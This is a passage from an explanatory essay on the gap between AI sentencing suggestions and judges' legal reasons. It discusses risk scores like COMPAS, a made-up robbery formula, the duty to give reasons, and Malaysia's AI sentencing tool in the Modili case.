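# The explanatory gap in human-AI collaborative sentencing decisions

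## How a sentence is decided and what an AI system can suggest

The explanatory gap in AI-assisted sentencing is the difference between having a suggestion from an AI system and having reasons for the sentence. The suggestion may be a proposed prison term, a typical sentence for similar cases, a score for the risk of reoffending or a drafted text. A reason is a consideration of fact or law that counts in favour of this sentence for this person, and that a judge can state, a defendant can contest and a higher court can review. Some systems also supply an explanation of how they reached their output, but the gap can remain even then. The phrase has no settled definition in the legal or technical literature. The practical problem is that the judge passes the sentence and has to answer for it, but may not know why the system made its suggestion.

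### What a judge does at sentencing

A judge sentences a defendant after a guilty plea or a conviction at trial. The legislature sets the outer limits for each offence, which can be wide. Robbery in England and Wales, for example, carries any sentence up to life imprisonment. Guidelines narrow the choice. Under the Sentencing Council's *Robbery* guideline for street robberies and less sophisticated commercial ones, the judge begins by grading the offender's culpability from A to C and the harm from 1 to 3. Threatening someone with a knife or a gun puts culpability in grade A, threatening with another weapon in B, and using minimal force in C. Each of the nine combinations of grades has a starting point and a range. The most serious combination starts at eight years' custody, with a range of seven to twelve years. The least serious starts at one year, with a range from a community order to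 three years' custody.

The judge moves up from the starting point for aggravating facts, such as previous convictions, significant planning or a vulnerable victim, and down for mitigating ones, such as remorse, immaturity or the sole care of a dependent relative. In later steps, the judge reduces the sentence for any guilty plea, decides whether the offender is dangerous enough for a life or extended sentence, sets the total if there are several offences, and gives reasons, as the law requires.

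Judges still have to use judgment when they apply the grid. In *Tyrone Conway* (2019), a Court of Appeal case reported by Crimeline, the robber had produced a hammer, which put culpability in grade B. The sentencing judge found that the victims had suffered no physical or psychological harm, being "made of stern stuff", although at least one of them had felt on edge ever since. He placed the harm in category 2, possibly towards category 3, and so started at four years rather than the two years set for category 3.

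American federal judges have a looser scheme. Since November 2025, they calculate an advisory range and then choose a sentence after considering factors Congress has listed in a statute, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025). Before then, courts had for years been relying more and more on the statutory factors, which cover a wider range of information about the defendant, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025).

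The purposes of punishment underlie all of this. For adults in England and Wales, the Sentencing Code, in its *Provisions applying to sentencing courts generally*, requires the court to have regard to five: punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation to people affected by the offence. A 2026 amendment, summarised by barristers at Drystone Chambers, adds that the public includes victims of crime. The Australian state of Victoria also has five purposes, but they differ slightly. The Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Purposes* lists denunciation, the open condemnation of what the offender did, as one of them.

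These purposes can conflict. For example, a nineteen-year-old may be facing sentence for his third robbery. Desert, the idea that punishment should match the wrong and the offender's blame for it, points towards a shorter term, because he is immature. Public protection may point towards a longer one, because young people with a record reoffend more often than older people do. Rehabilitation might favour a community sentence that lets him keep a job, while a judge who wants to deter others might think a prison term necessary whatever he is like. The law sets no fixed weights for these aims. The Sentencing Council's *Proposed new section entitled ‘Purposes and Effectiveness of Sentencing’*, a 2023 draft, leaves their weight to "vary from case to case", provided that any loss of liberty is commensurate with the seriousness of the offence. Choosing the weights is a large part of the judge's work,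 and it matters for anything an AI system might offer her, because most suggestions bear on only one purpose or blend several without separating them.

### Three kinds of suggestion

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, be reconvicted or miss court. *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms* (Ugwudike, 2025) traces the method to Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 searched parole records for factors associated with success or failure on parole. Developers still do much the same. They take the records of people who went through the justice system years ago, note who returned within some period, typically two years, and give weights to the features associated with reconviction. In Britain, the judge sees the score in a pre-sentence report, next to the probation officer's own recommendation. Ugwudike quotes official figures showing that 89% of reports proposing immediate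 custody in 2022 led to it. That figure measures agreement between judges and probation officers, but how much the score contributed is unknown.

COMPAS, the American tool at issue in the Wisconsin case State v. Loomis, is the most discussed example. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), describes the violence score in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) as a weighted sum of five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of noncompliance. The guide prints the formula but shows every weight only as "w", without its value. The software ranks the raw score against a norm group of other offenders, which each agency selects, and reports the rank in tenths. A score of 4 means that 60% of the group were rated higher risk and 30% lower risk, not that the person has a 40% chance of reoffending.

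In a worked example from Northpointe, a 51-year-old man has several earlier arrests for assault and other violent or weapons offences, enough to put him in the top tenth on the history-of-violence scale. His violence risk score is still only 3, which is low, because he was first arrested at 33, has complied with supervision and has only moderate problems with work and education. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, the score would be 8. Youth raises the score here, although the English robbery guideline lists it as a possible ground for a lighter sentence. The violence score also leaves out the current offence, because Northpointe found that it did not help to predict general violent reoffending. That is sensible for a forecast, but a court is sentencing the person for the current offence, so a score that omits it can inform only part of the decision. Northpointe adds that the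 scales identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, and it expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about one case in ten.

The second kind of suggestion is a sentence computed from past cases. Developers train the system on the sentences earlier judges imposed, and it estimates what courts have usually given in cases with the same recorded features. Malaysian courts have tried a tool of this sort. A risk tool predicts what the person will go on to do, such as commit a new offence or miss a court date, whereas this system predicts what the judge will decide. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges, labels the person's later conduct Y and the judge's decision D.

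One argument for predicting D comes from a study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, reported by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A model that predicted judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, plausibly because it dropped the irrelevant signals that swayed them from one case to the next. But a prediction of D also repeats any systematic patterns in the old decisions. If judges in the records punished one group more heavily for the same conduct, the computed sentence will repeat the difference. Those judges were also weighing desert, deterrence and protection together, so the computed sentence mixes these purposes in proportions that nobody wrote down.

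A language model produces the third kind of suggestion, text. Its developers train it to predict the next word in very large quantities of writing, and usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers. When a judge asks for draft sentencing remarks, the model writes text that plausibly follows from her request and any case papers or guidelines she has supplied. The draft may contain a term of months, but unless someone has connected the model to a database or another tool, that figure need not be based on any count of reconvictions or set of comparable sentences. Unlike a bare number, the draft is already phrased as reasons.

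### Tools used before trial

Much of the best-known evidence about judges and algorithms comes not from sentencing but from earlier decisions about whether to release a defendant who is still presumed innocent. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a tool for these decisions. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 American jurisdictions. It separately estimates how likely a released defendant is to fail to appear in court, to be arrested, and to be arrested for a violent offence.

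The PSA needs only nine factors, covering age, the current charge, criminal history and past court appearances, and uses a different subset for each outcome. According to the table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a charge already pending at the time of arrest counts towards all three outcomes, while a missed court date more than two years old counts towards one. The points for each factor are public. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the designers obtained them by logistic regression, a standard method for relating several factors to a yes-or-no outcome, and rounded the results to whole numbers. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's rules for courts (2022) require every report to show the person's result on each factor as well as the three scores. They also forbid calculating the scores by hand, to avoid mistakes.

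The PSA produces scores but does not recommend release or detention; local officials draw up a separate matrix that links the scores to suggested conditions of release. A forecast covers less of the legal question at sentencing than at bail. The bail judges whom Kleinberg and colleagues studied could by law consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so a good forecast came close to what they had to decide. A sentencing judge ordinarily considers retribution and deterrence as well, so applying results from bail hearings to sentencing requires further argument. A product's name can hide this difference. COMPAS, for example, includes a pretrial scale as well as scales for reoffending.

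### Secrecy, complexity and lack of training

A black box is a model whose user cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A judge may also lack the statistical training to understand a model that is open and fairly simple. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, separates the same three obstacles, somewhat confusingly calling secret models "proprietary", models that nobody can follow "natural", and models that an expert could explain "complex". He separates them because they need different remedies. A court can order an owner to disclose a proprietary model, and it can call an expert to interpret a complex one. Either step does little for a natural model, where Chesterman sees a choice between finding new forms of explanation, accepting that some decisions will go unexplained, and keeping the machine out of the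 decision.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that COMPAS uses so many variables (137) that a typing error in someone's record is hard to spot, and that because it is proprietary, nobody outside the company can check a calculation. Their attempt to reconstruct the score illustrates the problem with secrecy. The company's documentation says the raw score depends linearly on age. If so, the lowest possible scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers everywhere else, would fall on a straight line. In data from Broward County, Florida, the slope instead changed with age. For the general reoffending score, each additional year lowered the minimum by about 0.056 points up to age 33, about 0.032 from 33 to 50, and about 0.021 after that.

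Rudin and colleagues could only partly test some of their assumptions, and they call their result a conjecture that only the company could confirm. Even so, it casts doubt on earlier work, including the 2016 analysis in which ProPublica's journalists assumed a linear relationship and accused COMPAS of racial bias. A judge working through a sentencing list has much less information than these three researchers, who had a large dataset and could still only make an informed guess about how one variable works.

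Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk tools now in use appear to be actuarial, meaning that they are classical statistical models with fixed weights rather than modern machine learning. The only deployed exception they could identify was a parole system in Pennsylvania, which uses a random forest, a method that pools the results of many decision trees. Ugwudike, writing mainly about Britain, describes a larger role for machine learning and says that several tools now use more advanced techniques. Both accounts can be true, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed mostly American studies and describe most tools, not all, as actuarial.

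If the review is right, secrecy often matters more than complexity for risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not draw this inference themselves, but other evidence is consistent with it. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) reports that some of the most widely used tools are secret models owned by private companies, and links such problems to a decade of lawsuits. A legislature or a court can end this secrecy by ordering disclosure. The inference does not extend to language models, which are so complex that publishing all their billions of numerical settings would not let a judge trace how a draft was produced.

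### An invented robbery case

A small example makes these points easier to handle. Suppose that a judge has to sentence a man for robbery. He has two prior convictions, he showed a weapon, and he pleaded guilty. The court's software computes a suggested term like this:

**suggested months = 12 + 4p + 10w − 6g + 3pw**

Here p is the number of prior convictions, w is 1 if the robber showed a weapon, and g is 1 if he pleaded guilty; w and g are otherwise 0. The formula is made up, with small numbers so that anyone can check the arithmetic. It stands in for one whose weights were fitted to past robbery sentences. With p = 2, w = 1 and g = 1, the sum is 12 + 8 + 10 − 6 + 6 = 30 months.

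The last term, 3pw, is zero unless the robber both has a record and showed a weapon. Each prior conviction therefore adds four months if he showed no weapon and seven if he did. The effect of a weapon likewise depends on his record, adding ten months for a first offender but sixteen for this man.

The formula has no terms for harm to the victim, planning, remorse or immaturity, all of which the English guideline covers. Its weapon factor is also crude, because it can only be one or zero. The English guideline separates knives and guns from other weapons, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) addresses how the robber used a firearm, with separate wording for a specific threat such as pointing it at a particular victim.

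The judge, however, sees only "30 months", not the formula behind it. She cannot tell whether the figure assumes immediate prison. This now matters in England and Wales, where the *Sentencing Act 2026* allows a court to suspend a term of up to three years for anyone convicted since 22 March 2026. She also cannot tell whether the figure already includes the reduction for the guilty plea. If it does and she takes off the usual reduction herself, the man gets credit for his plea twice.

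## Why an explanation of the output is not yet a reason for the sentence

Suppose the supplier of the court's software now shows the judge the formula behind the robber's 30 months. She then knows why the software produced that figure, but she still has to decide whether 30 months is right for this man. If she passes that sentence, his lawyer may wonder what led her to it. "Why 30 months?" can mean any of these three questions, so people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

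Lawyers sometimes treat explaining an algorithm's output as the same thing as giving reasons for a sentence. Law360's *Duty to give AI reasons* approves of Canadian judicial guidelines that liken explainability in AI to a judge's duty to give reasons. Deeks makes a more careful connection in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. She thinks judges have an incentive to demand explanations of sentencing algorithms because they must give reasons for a sentence and want to avoid reversal on appeal. She hopes courts will then work out, case by case, what a good explanation looks like. An explanation can help a judge, but even a perfect one leaves her with much of the work of justifying the sentence.

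### What the formula explains

The formula fully explains the software's figure of 30 months. Without the robber's two previous convictions, the figure would be 16 months, so they add 14 months, nearly half the sentence.

The developers fitted the formula's weights to past sentences, so the 14 months it adds for two previous convictions reflects the longer terms that judges gave to robbers with more convictions. It does not show that those judges were right, or that adding 14 months is fair here. English law treats previous convictions as aggravating, for more than one reason. A judge may blame a man more for offending again after an earlier punishment, or she may think him more dangerous. Neither reason supports much of an increase if the defendant is now 40 and both convictions were for shoplifting when he was 18. The formula ignores the age and seriousness of convictions, so it still adds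 the same 14 months as it would for two recent robberies at knifepoint.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a simple algorithm for allocating donated organs that weighs accepted factors sensibly but also reduces a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Anyone can understand this algorithm, and understanding it would make people trust it less. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu conclude that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for using an algorithm ethically, and that the people affected need a justification instead. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes a real system that learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by looking for snow in the picture. The snow helps explain how the system classified the animals, but it is not a good ground for calling an animal a wolf. Tasioulas argues that an explanation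 of a legal decision has to justify the decision.

Explanations give a judge better grounds for rejecting a suggestion than for accepting it. The formula takes six months off for a guilty plea, a sixth of the 36 months it would otherwise suggest. Under the English guideline on guilty pleas, a defendant who pleads guilty at the first opportunity normally gets a third off, which would be 12 months, leaving 24. A judge who can read the formula will spot the discrepancy and can correct it. If she found no such mistake, she would know only that the formula had passed one check. She would still need her own view of the weapon, the record and everything the formula omits.

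What led her to the sentence is a separate question. She may have decided on 30 months before looking at the screen, or she may have relied on the software because she trusts it or had nineteen more cases that day. Philosophers call the considerations that moved someone to act her motivating reasons, and those that actually support the action normative reasons. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man who gives blood because he wants a free test for an infection he suspects he has. His motive explains why he went to the donation van but does not justify going, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

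### The duty to give reasons

A sentencing judge is legally required to give reasons for the sentence, and these must at least include normative reasons. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial without mentioning reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights has long treated them as part of a fair trial. Judges need not answer every point, but they must address arguments that could decide the case. In Ruiz Torija v. Spain (1994), the European Court found a violation because a Spanish appeal court had ruled for a landlord without addressing the tenant's argument that the claim was out of time. How much a judge must write depends on the kind of decision and the circumstances. An appeal court can sometimes simply endorse the lower court's reasons, and a defendant who sat through every hearing may be able to work out the reasons even if the judgment leaves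 them implicit.

The English rule is more specific. Section 52 of the Sentencing Code requires the court to state its reasons for the sentence in open court, in ordinary language and in general terms. The judge must also identify any relevant sentencing guideline and explain how she followed it or why following it would have been contrary to the interests of justice.

Section 3553(c) of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires American federal judges to state in open court, at sentencing, their reasons for "the particular sentence". If the guideline range spans more than 24 months, the judge must also say why she chose that point within it. If she goes outside the range, she must give her specific reason both in court and in writing.

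The federal duty to explain a sentence can be light in practice. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rita v. United States* (2007), the judge should say enough to satisfy an appeal court that he has considered the parties' arguments and has a reasoned basis for his decision. He can say less if he relies on the Sentencing Commission's reasoning about typical cases and has found that the case is typical. If a party offers a serious argument for a different sentence, he must normally explain why he rejects it. Victor Rita had asked for leniency because of his poor health, military service and the danger he might face in prison. The judge gave him 33 months, the bottom of the range, with very little explanation, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence.

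However, a judge must give at least a minimal explanation. Criminal Legal News' *District Court's Failure to Offer Explanation for Its Sentence Constitutes Plain Error* reports a case in which a judge imposed 87 months and said only that he had heard counsel and read the submissions and the statutory factors. The appeal court held that this was plain error, serious enough to correct even though the defendant had not objected at the hearing. The judge had named what went into his decision without saying how any of it supported 87 months. A printout of the robber's inputs (two convictions, a weapon, a plea) would have the same defect, and adding the weights would only partly fix it.

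Courts and scholars usually give three purposes for the duty to give reasons. Reasons show the parties that the judge heard them. They also let the losing side decide whether to appeal and the higher court find mistakes. Finally, they restrain arbitrary power, because a judge who has to justify a sentence in public is more likely to think it through. A federal appeals court gives much the same list in United States v. Sawyer (2018), extracted on the legal research site Alexi, and adds public confidence in the courts.

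Explaining the formula serves some of these purposes better than others. Suppose the robber's lawyer has argued that he is remorseful and looks after a disabled sister. The formula has no term for either, so explaining it tells the man only that his best points did not affect the software's output. He needs to hear whether the judge considered them. On appeal, the higher court could check the addition and see that the software had counted someone else's conviction, but it could not tell from the formula why the judge thought a caring responsibility made no difference. Disclosing the weights may restrain the supplier, but it does not restrain the judge. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) compares explanation tools with the functions of reason-giving in law in this way and finds that the functions differ between groups of people, so an explanation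 that helps a developer debug a model may do nothing for a defendant.

How much this matters also depends on how demanding the duty to give reasons is. Lawyers distinguish a formal duty, which a judge meets by giving reasons, good or bad, from a substantive duty, which requires fuller and sounder reasoning. The European standard is largely formal, while Brazil and Mexico require more. Under a purely formal duty, a judge might be able to read out the software's explanation in place of reasons, especially if nobody had raised an argument that the explanation failed to address. Under a substantive duty, the substitution would be immediately obvious. Some scholars therefore want to widen the duty for judges who use AI.

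### Whether the stated reasons must be the real ones

A judge could accept all of this and still be less than frank if she sees 30 months on the screen, finds it convenient, and then justifies it with two good paragraphs about the weapon, the record and the plea. Scholars of judicial candour disagree about whether this is wrong, and no general rule of law settles the matter. Some hold that a judge must disclose the considerations that actually moved her. Others would let her offer any reasons she sincerely believes justify the result, even if something else moved her.

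Legal practice mostly fits the looser view. Slides published by AI-Law Bridge summarise the tradition as one in which giving reasons shows that a decision accords with accepted standards, and need not describe how the person reached it. Babic and colleagues give the example of an American appeal judge who suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, leans towards the police. She reviews the reasons he gave and does not examine his motives, unless there is evidence of, for example, a bribe. The law professor Eugene Volokh applies the same standard to machines. According to Tasioulas, Volokh would accept an AI judge whose opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. The AI's reasons would have to support its decision, but they would not have to be what caused it.

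Tasioulas rejects this. He thinks people are entitled to some assurance that an official decided as she did because of the law, and didn't just happen to reach a lawful result. If the real cause was different, he considers a justification composed afterwards a "fool's gold version" of what the law promises. He is arguing against a machine that replaces an appellate judge, so his argument needs some adjusting for a human judge who takes advice. She can respond to legal reasons, but the danger is that in this case she responded to the number instead.

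The explanatory gap is wider on the stricter view. On the looser view, the judge can close it without learning anything about the software. She works through the guideline, considers the lawyers' arguments, and concludes that 30 months is justified. Her reasons would be no worse if the formula stayed secret. On the stricter view, if the software's number influenced her, she has to say so, and someone can then fairly ask why it should have. To begin answering, she needs an explanation of the output, but she also needs an argument that the factors it reveals should count.

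The stricter view is hard to dismiss because a judge's reasons rarely justify only one sentence length. If the screen had shown 24 months and the judge would then have imposed 24 with the same two paragraphs, those paragraphs justify a range of sentences that includes both figures, and the software's output determined which one she imposed. Six months in prison would then depend on something she never mentioned. Federal law tolerates some of this. A judge who picks 30 months from a range of 27 to 33 does not have to explain that choice, because the range spans only six months. But people usually assume that the judge settles the exact figure from her own sense of the case, and a defendant has some grounds for complaint if an unexplained number determines it instead.

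A judge's openness about relying on a risk score does little by itself to help the defendant challenge it. In the Loomis case, the sentencing judge said that the COMPAS assessment had identified the defendant as a high risk, and listed the risk tools among his grounds for refusing probation. Chesterman notes that neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the software had reached its scores. The defence therefore had little basis for contesting them.

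### De Oliveira's argument

*De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) sets out the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira's argument that giving reasons is part of what makes a decision judicial, as well as a safeguard that makes it transparent. On his account, a court can bind the parties only with a justification that is specific to the case, open to review, and authored by a human judge who can defend it. He argues that statistical systems cannot supply such a justification, however accurate they are in the aggregate, because they produce correlations. AI may therefore support a judge's decision but may not substitute for it, and the test is whether human-authored reasoning "remains the operative legal act". Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, also considers AI structurally incompatible with judging.

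The claim about authority fits some legal systems better than others. The constitution of Brazil, De Oliveira's own country, requires courts to give reasons for all their decisions and makes decisions without reasons void. American practice is less strict. In United States v. Pruitt, a federal appeals court said that every defendant deserves an oral explanation from the judge at sentencing, but it upheld a sentence imposed without one because the judge had adopted the probation service's report in open court and the facts in the report were adequate to support the sentence. Clausen complains that appeal courts affirm sentences that judges imposed in breach of the statutory duty. Jury verdicts are also binding, although juries give no reasons.

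De Oliveira could reply that he asks only for a justification to be available, and in Pruitt the report contained one. This reading is more defensible, but if reasons in someone else's document can justify a sentence, it is harder to insist that the judge must have authored them. European law raises the same difficulty by letting appeal judges endorse the reasoning of the court below. All these judges can be called on to defend the reasons they adopted, so the ability to defend them seems to matter more than authorship. Tasioulas helps to explain why a person should defend them. A judge takes responsibility for one decision towards the person who has to live with it, whereas software developers are answerable in a diffuse way to everyone their product affects. Defendants can value a judge's taking responsibility even if they think the sentence is badly wrong.

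The claim about correlations is right about a bare output but too broad as a claim about what judges may use. "Robbers with two convictions who showed a weapon usually get about 30 months" is not a reason for giving this man 30 months unless something makes the usual sentence relevant. Still, ordinary reasons often rely on correlations. A judge who lengthens a term to protect the public relies on some generalisation about who reoffends, whether it comes from a statistician or from her own experience on the bench. The law makes public protection a proper aim, the correlation is evidence of how far that aim applies in the case, and the judge decides how much weight to give it against the other aims. A risk score can be part of that argument, though not the whole of it, if she knows roughly what it measures and the defendant can challenge it.

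De Oliveira's standard would allow such a use, since the judge is still doing the reasoning. It is less clear how the standard would apply to a judge who reads a suggestion, agrees, and signs reasons that would have fitted several other figures just as well. On paper, human-authored reasoning would be the operative legal act. To establish whether it was in fact, someone would have to investigate what led her to that figure, which appeal courts generally decline to do.

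### Guidelines, averages and like cases

A defender of the software can object that this argument would also count against sentencing guidelines, which are general too. The English grid assigns one starting point to every robbery with the same grades of culpability and harm, and nobody says that a judge who cites it has failed to give reasons. When the U.S. Sentencing Commission wrote the first federal guidelines in the 1980s, it did something not so different from fitting a formula, since it began with some 10,000 reports on past cases to see what judges had been doing.

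Courts have accepted arithmetic as a statement of reasons. In U.S. v. Gonzalez (1998), extracted by Alexi, two defendants complained that the judge had not explained their sentences adequately. The appeals court disagreed because the judge had gone through their offence levels, criminal histories and recommended ranges, so they knew how the court "numerically arrived at" the result. If that was enough, why can't the robbery judge read out 12 + 8 + 10 + 6 − 6 as the reasons for the sentence?

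The difference is mostly one of legal authority. In 1998, the guidelines still bound federal judges, and a judge who had calculated the range correctly had little left to justify. Congress had set up the commission to decide questions such as how much a criminal record should add to a sentence. The commission started from past practice but changed it where it seemed irrational or inconsistent, or where Congress had told it to. The guidelines have been advisory since 2005, but the statute still requires judges to consider them. A supplier's formula has no such standing. The extra six months it adds to a robber's sentence for two convictions and a weapon together came from the data, not from a decision by anyone with the power to make it.

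It follows that a legislature could turn the formula into law, and a judge could then cite it as she now cites a guideline. The law might be crude and unjust, but its generality would not be the problem. This counts against any argument that rests only on the statistical origin of a suggestion. The judge would still have to look at the defendant and decide whether the general rule fits him, as she must even with an authoritative guideline. At the hearing in Rita, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, Justice Breyer asked whether it would be enough for a judge to say that he thought the guidelines sentence was reasonable. The defence lawyer said it would not. The Court's eventual decision allowed a brief explanation, but on the basis that the judge had found the case typical and had considered the arguments for treating it differently.

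The objection is stronger when it is based on consistency. Under section 3553(a)(6), federal judges must consider the need to avoid "unwarranted sentence disparities" between defendants with similar records who are guilty of similar conduct. In Gall v. United States (2007), as quoted in the Federal Judicial Center's *An Outline of Selected Appellate Cases After Gall and Kimbrough*, the Supreme Court made the guidelines the starting point partly to secure nationwide consistency, but said they are not the only consideration. So if similar robbers usually get 30 months, that can be a legal reason to give this one 30 months. This is the strongest argument for a sentence computed from past cases. No similar argument supports a risk score, because it contains no information about the sentences other defendants received.

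Inconsistency is a serious wrong in its own right. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases, randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. An algorithm with fixed code would at least treat identical applications identically. He acknowledges that people disagree about whether a defendant has grounds for complaint when an indistinguishable offender gets a lighter sentence and both sentences are lawful, but for the sake of argument he counts equal treatment as part of the rule of law.

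To use consistency as a reason, though, the judge has to show that the cases are alike in the ways that matter. The formula compares robberies on only three features. It would class a man who waved a stick at a shopkeeper with one who held a knife to a child's throat if their records and pleas matched. It also doesn't show whether a difference in sentence would be warranted, and the statute is directed only at unwarranted differences. And since a computed sentence repeats any bias in the old ones, following the average could mean applying an unjust sentence more consistently.

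She could deal with some of this if the software showed her how many cases lay behind the 30 months, which courts they came from, what features made them comparable, and how widely the sentences varied. An average of 30 months supports a much stronger argument if nearly every sentence fell between 27 and 33 months than if they ranged from a community order to six years. With those facts, she could say in open court that robbers like this one ordinarily receive about 30 months and that nothing in his case calls for a different sentence. His lawyer could then point to the shoplifting convictions and argue that they do call for a different sentence.

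## What a judge can do with a suggestion she cannot explain

Suppose the supplier keeps its formula secret. The judge in the robbery case sees 30 months on her screen, and nobody in the courtroom can tell her how the software arrived at that figure. She can ignore it, adopt it as it stands, adopt it and write her own reasons, or use it to check a sentence she has already reached. For each option, it matters whether her stated reasons would support the sentence if there had been no suggestion, and whether those reasons actually led her to impose it.

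### The four courses

If the judge ignores the software's figure, her reasons have to support the sentence without it, and they explain her decision as well as any judge's reasons do. But she learns nothing from the software about what other courts have given similar robbers. Ignoring the figure also works only if she can put it out of her mind after reading it.

If the judge adopts the figure unchanged, she might say in court that the software suggested 30 months and that she sees no reason to differ. She would be frank about what persuaded her, but the suggestion would be her only reason. It would be a weak one, because she cannot say whether the 30 months reflects the knife, the shoplifting convictions or a typing error.

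Most judges would want to say more. If a judge adopts the software's suggestion of 30 months and then justifies it in two paragraphs of her own, her reasons could support the sentence without the software. That is enough on the looser view of judicial candour, even though she doesn't disclose in those paragraphs that she took the figure from the software.

Using the suggestion as a check looks like the best of the four options, but it can still lead to a sentence the judge cannot fully explain. She works through the guideline, settles on 24 months and writes down why before looking at the screen. If the software also shows 24, her reasons justify the sentence and describe how she reached it. But in this case it shows 30, and she cannot tell whether she overlooked something or the software left out something she considered. The whole difference comes from the formula's smaller reduction for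 the guilty plea. If she could read the formula, she would keep her 24 months. Because she can't, she may go up to 27 to be safe, and she would have no reason to give for the extra three months.

An appeal court would struggle to tell from her remarks whether she never looked at the AI's suggestion, copied it, or looked at it only at the end, because she could have written the same two paragraphs in each case.

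### The Malaysian sentencing tool

Malaysian magistrates have faced this choice since 19 February 2020, when a court in Kota Kinabalu, in the state of Sabah, sentenced two men for drug possession with the help of an AI system. Sarawak Information Systems, owned by the government of neighbouring Sarawak, developed the system for the courts of both states, which wanted more consistent sentences and faster hearings. In Liew's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, their Chief Judge says that reading the past decisions lawyers submit takes at least an hour, whereas the system needs a few minutes. While reading those decisions, a judge might also form her own view of the right sentence.

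The system initially covered drug possession and rape, according to the New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020). Its developers trained it on cases from the two states between 2014 and 2019. *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think-tank, considered this dataset rather limited.

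The judge or magistrate enters facts about the case, and the system recommends a sentence based on patterns in earlier sentences. Accounts of the inputs differ. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), part of a survey of AI in criminal justice, lists the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, plus the quantity of drugs in drug cases. The Chief Judge's list, as Liew reports it, includes gender and "past acquittals" but not criminal record or drug quantity. "Acquittals" may be a slip for convictions. If it isn't, the system took into account cases in which a court had found the defendant not guilty. In rape cases, one input is whether the victim suffered psychological distress. Sanghvi, See and colleagues (2022), in *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia*, object that the system accepts only yes or no, although distress varies in degree.

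The developers removed race to reduce bias but kept nationality. A magistrate could hardly say that she was adding a month because the defendant was foreign or unmarried. But if she adopts a term this system suggests, she cannot rule out that she has added time for one of those reasons.

Nobody has published how the system turns these inputs into a number of months. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, a dissertation that draws on an interview with the courts' AI committee, Mohd Nizam (2021) describes the system as machine learning and reports that the model's details were confidential. The committee hoped that the judiciary would eventually own the model, so that defendants could see how it worked.

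### Public Prosecutor v Denis P. Modili

Denis Modili, a 43-year-old father of seven who had possessed 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, was one of the two men sentenced that day. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, told the magistrate, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, that she should consider only the material before the court. He said he feared the system "might affect the court's thinking in sentencing". The defence also argued that using it breached articles 5(1) and 8(1) of the Federal Constitution, which protect personal liberty and equality before the law. The magistrate answered that the system would help her decide and would use data based on both sides' arguments.

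The system recommended ten months in prison, with a calculated probability of 54.31% (Daud, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System*). The court read the recommendation to the defendant, Modili, and explained the system to him before accepting his guilty plea for a second time. The then Chief Judge, who was watching from the courtroom, said afterwards that defendants could change their plea once they knew the sentence the system had suggested. A suggestion can therefore affect the plea as well as the sentence, even though the defendant can explain its basis no better than the magistrate can.

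The percentage is hard to interpret. Daud writes that the system recommends either a fine or imprisonment, whichever has the larger proportion, so 54.31% might mean that the model assigned prison only a slightly higher probability than a fine. Modili's case would then have been close to the line between the two. The figure might instead mean that the model assigned that probability to a term of ten months and divided the other 45.69% among all other sentences, which would make ten months by far the most common result. Under either reading, 54.31% is not the probability that ten months was the right sentence.

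The second defendant, Christopher Mainol, was 26 and had possessed 0.16 grams, sixteen times as much as Modili. The system recommended nine months for him, one month less than for Modili. There may be a good explanation, since Modili was already serving eight months for another drug offence. His age or work could also explain the difference. Neither the magistrate nor Ismail, who represented both men, had access to the model, so they could not find out.

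She gave Mainol the recommended nine months, but she gave Modili twelve, two more than the system suggested. Drug cases were very common in the area, and she wanted to send a clear message to offenders and would-be offenders. Modili could dispute that reasoning on appeal, but the reported reasons explain the two months she added better than the ten the system suggested. There is also a risk of counting deterrence twice, like the risk with the robber's guilty plea, because local courts may already have considered it in the cases used to train the system.

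Modili appealed, and the High Court cut the sentence to six months. It gave no reason for the reduction and did not address the constitutional objection. The court therefore left open whether a Malaysian court may sentence in this way, and gave magistrates no guidance on how to treat future recommendations.

### How the tool spread

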